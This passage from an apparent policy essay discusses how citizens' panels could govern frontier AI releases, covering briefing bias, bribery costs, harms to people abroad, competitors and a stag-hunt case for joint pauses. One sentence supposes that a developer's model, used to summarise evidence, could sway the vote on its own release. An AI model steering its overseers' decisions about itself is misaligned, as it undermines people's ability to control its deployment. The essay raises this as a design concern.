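Lotteries stop a developer from choosing the panel's members, but the developer could still influence what they read. In Anthropic's exercise, the researchers wrote the first 21 statements and decided which others to remove. OpenAI chose the prompts in its study. Academics and outside groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked whether the briefing materials for the 2025 forum on agents were balanced. A release panel could go further by letting the developer and its critics each call half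 of the witnesses.

The poorer developer could profit from bribing members, although Spinoza thought nobody would try to bribe a large council. It would have to bribe 18 members to turn a vote of 68 to 32 into a tie. At $1m each, that would cost $18m, and the developer would gain about $100m by avoiding the delay. The office should therefore keep members' names secret until they have voted, bar them from working for a developer for some years, and make it a crime to offer or accept a bribe.

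The panel also shouldn't use the developer's own models to summarise the evidence. Otherwise a model could influence the vote on its own release, the problem Chandra and colleagues leave unsolved.

### People affected abroad

A national panel may approve a release that mainly endangers people in other countries. Suppose its country would receive the developer's $1bn gain and half of the users' $2bn benefit, but suffer only a tenth of the $5bn expected harm. The country would gain a net $1.5bn from the release, while everyone else would lose a net $3.5bn.

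A law could require the developer to consult a second panel of people from other countries, whose objection would have the same effect as the first panel's. Recruiting them is possible, since Meta once gathered more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual worlds. Understanding them all equally well would be harder. One of OpenAI's grant teams found that speech-recognition software worked poorly for several languages of the Philippines.

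Some groups are already working towards something similar. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes an international survey on how much people trust AI agents, and the Citizens' Track on AI campaign calls for citizens' assemblies to have a central place in international talks. The main obstacle is that a government has little reason to let foreigners delay its own companies unless other governments offer its citizens the same right.

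### Rivals under no such duty

A developer that must consult could lose customers to one that does not have to. Applying the duty to every company that sells a model in the country, wherever the company is based, would remove most of this disadvantage in the domestic market. It would not help in foreign markets or stop someone abroad from publishing an equivalent model with open weights, so the panel should ask how soon such a release is likely.

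In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) argues that the race is less hopeless than this suggests. The essay compares developers to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose a joint pause is worth $3bn to each of two developers, racing is worth $1bn whatever the other does, and pausing alone is worth nothing. Each should pause if it thinks the chance that the other will pause is more than one in three.

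On this view, developers mainly need assurance about one another. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators invited by the developers can provide it, especially to a rival government. They propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and states.

A national panel could provide some of the same assurance on a smaller scale. It would see several developers' release plans in confidence, so it could recommend the same delay to all of them and announce when each had agreed. The developers would not have to show each other their plans, which should reduce the risk of breaking competition law. But this would work only for developers the panel covers, and only if they really prefer a joint pause to winning the race.
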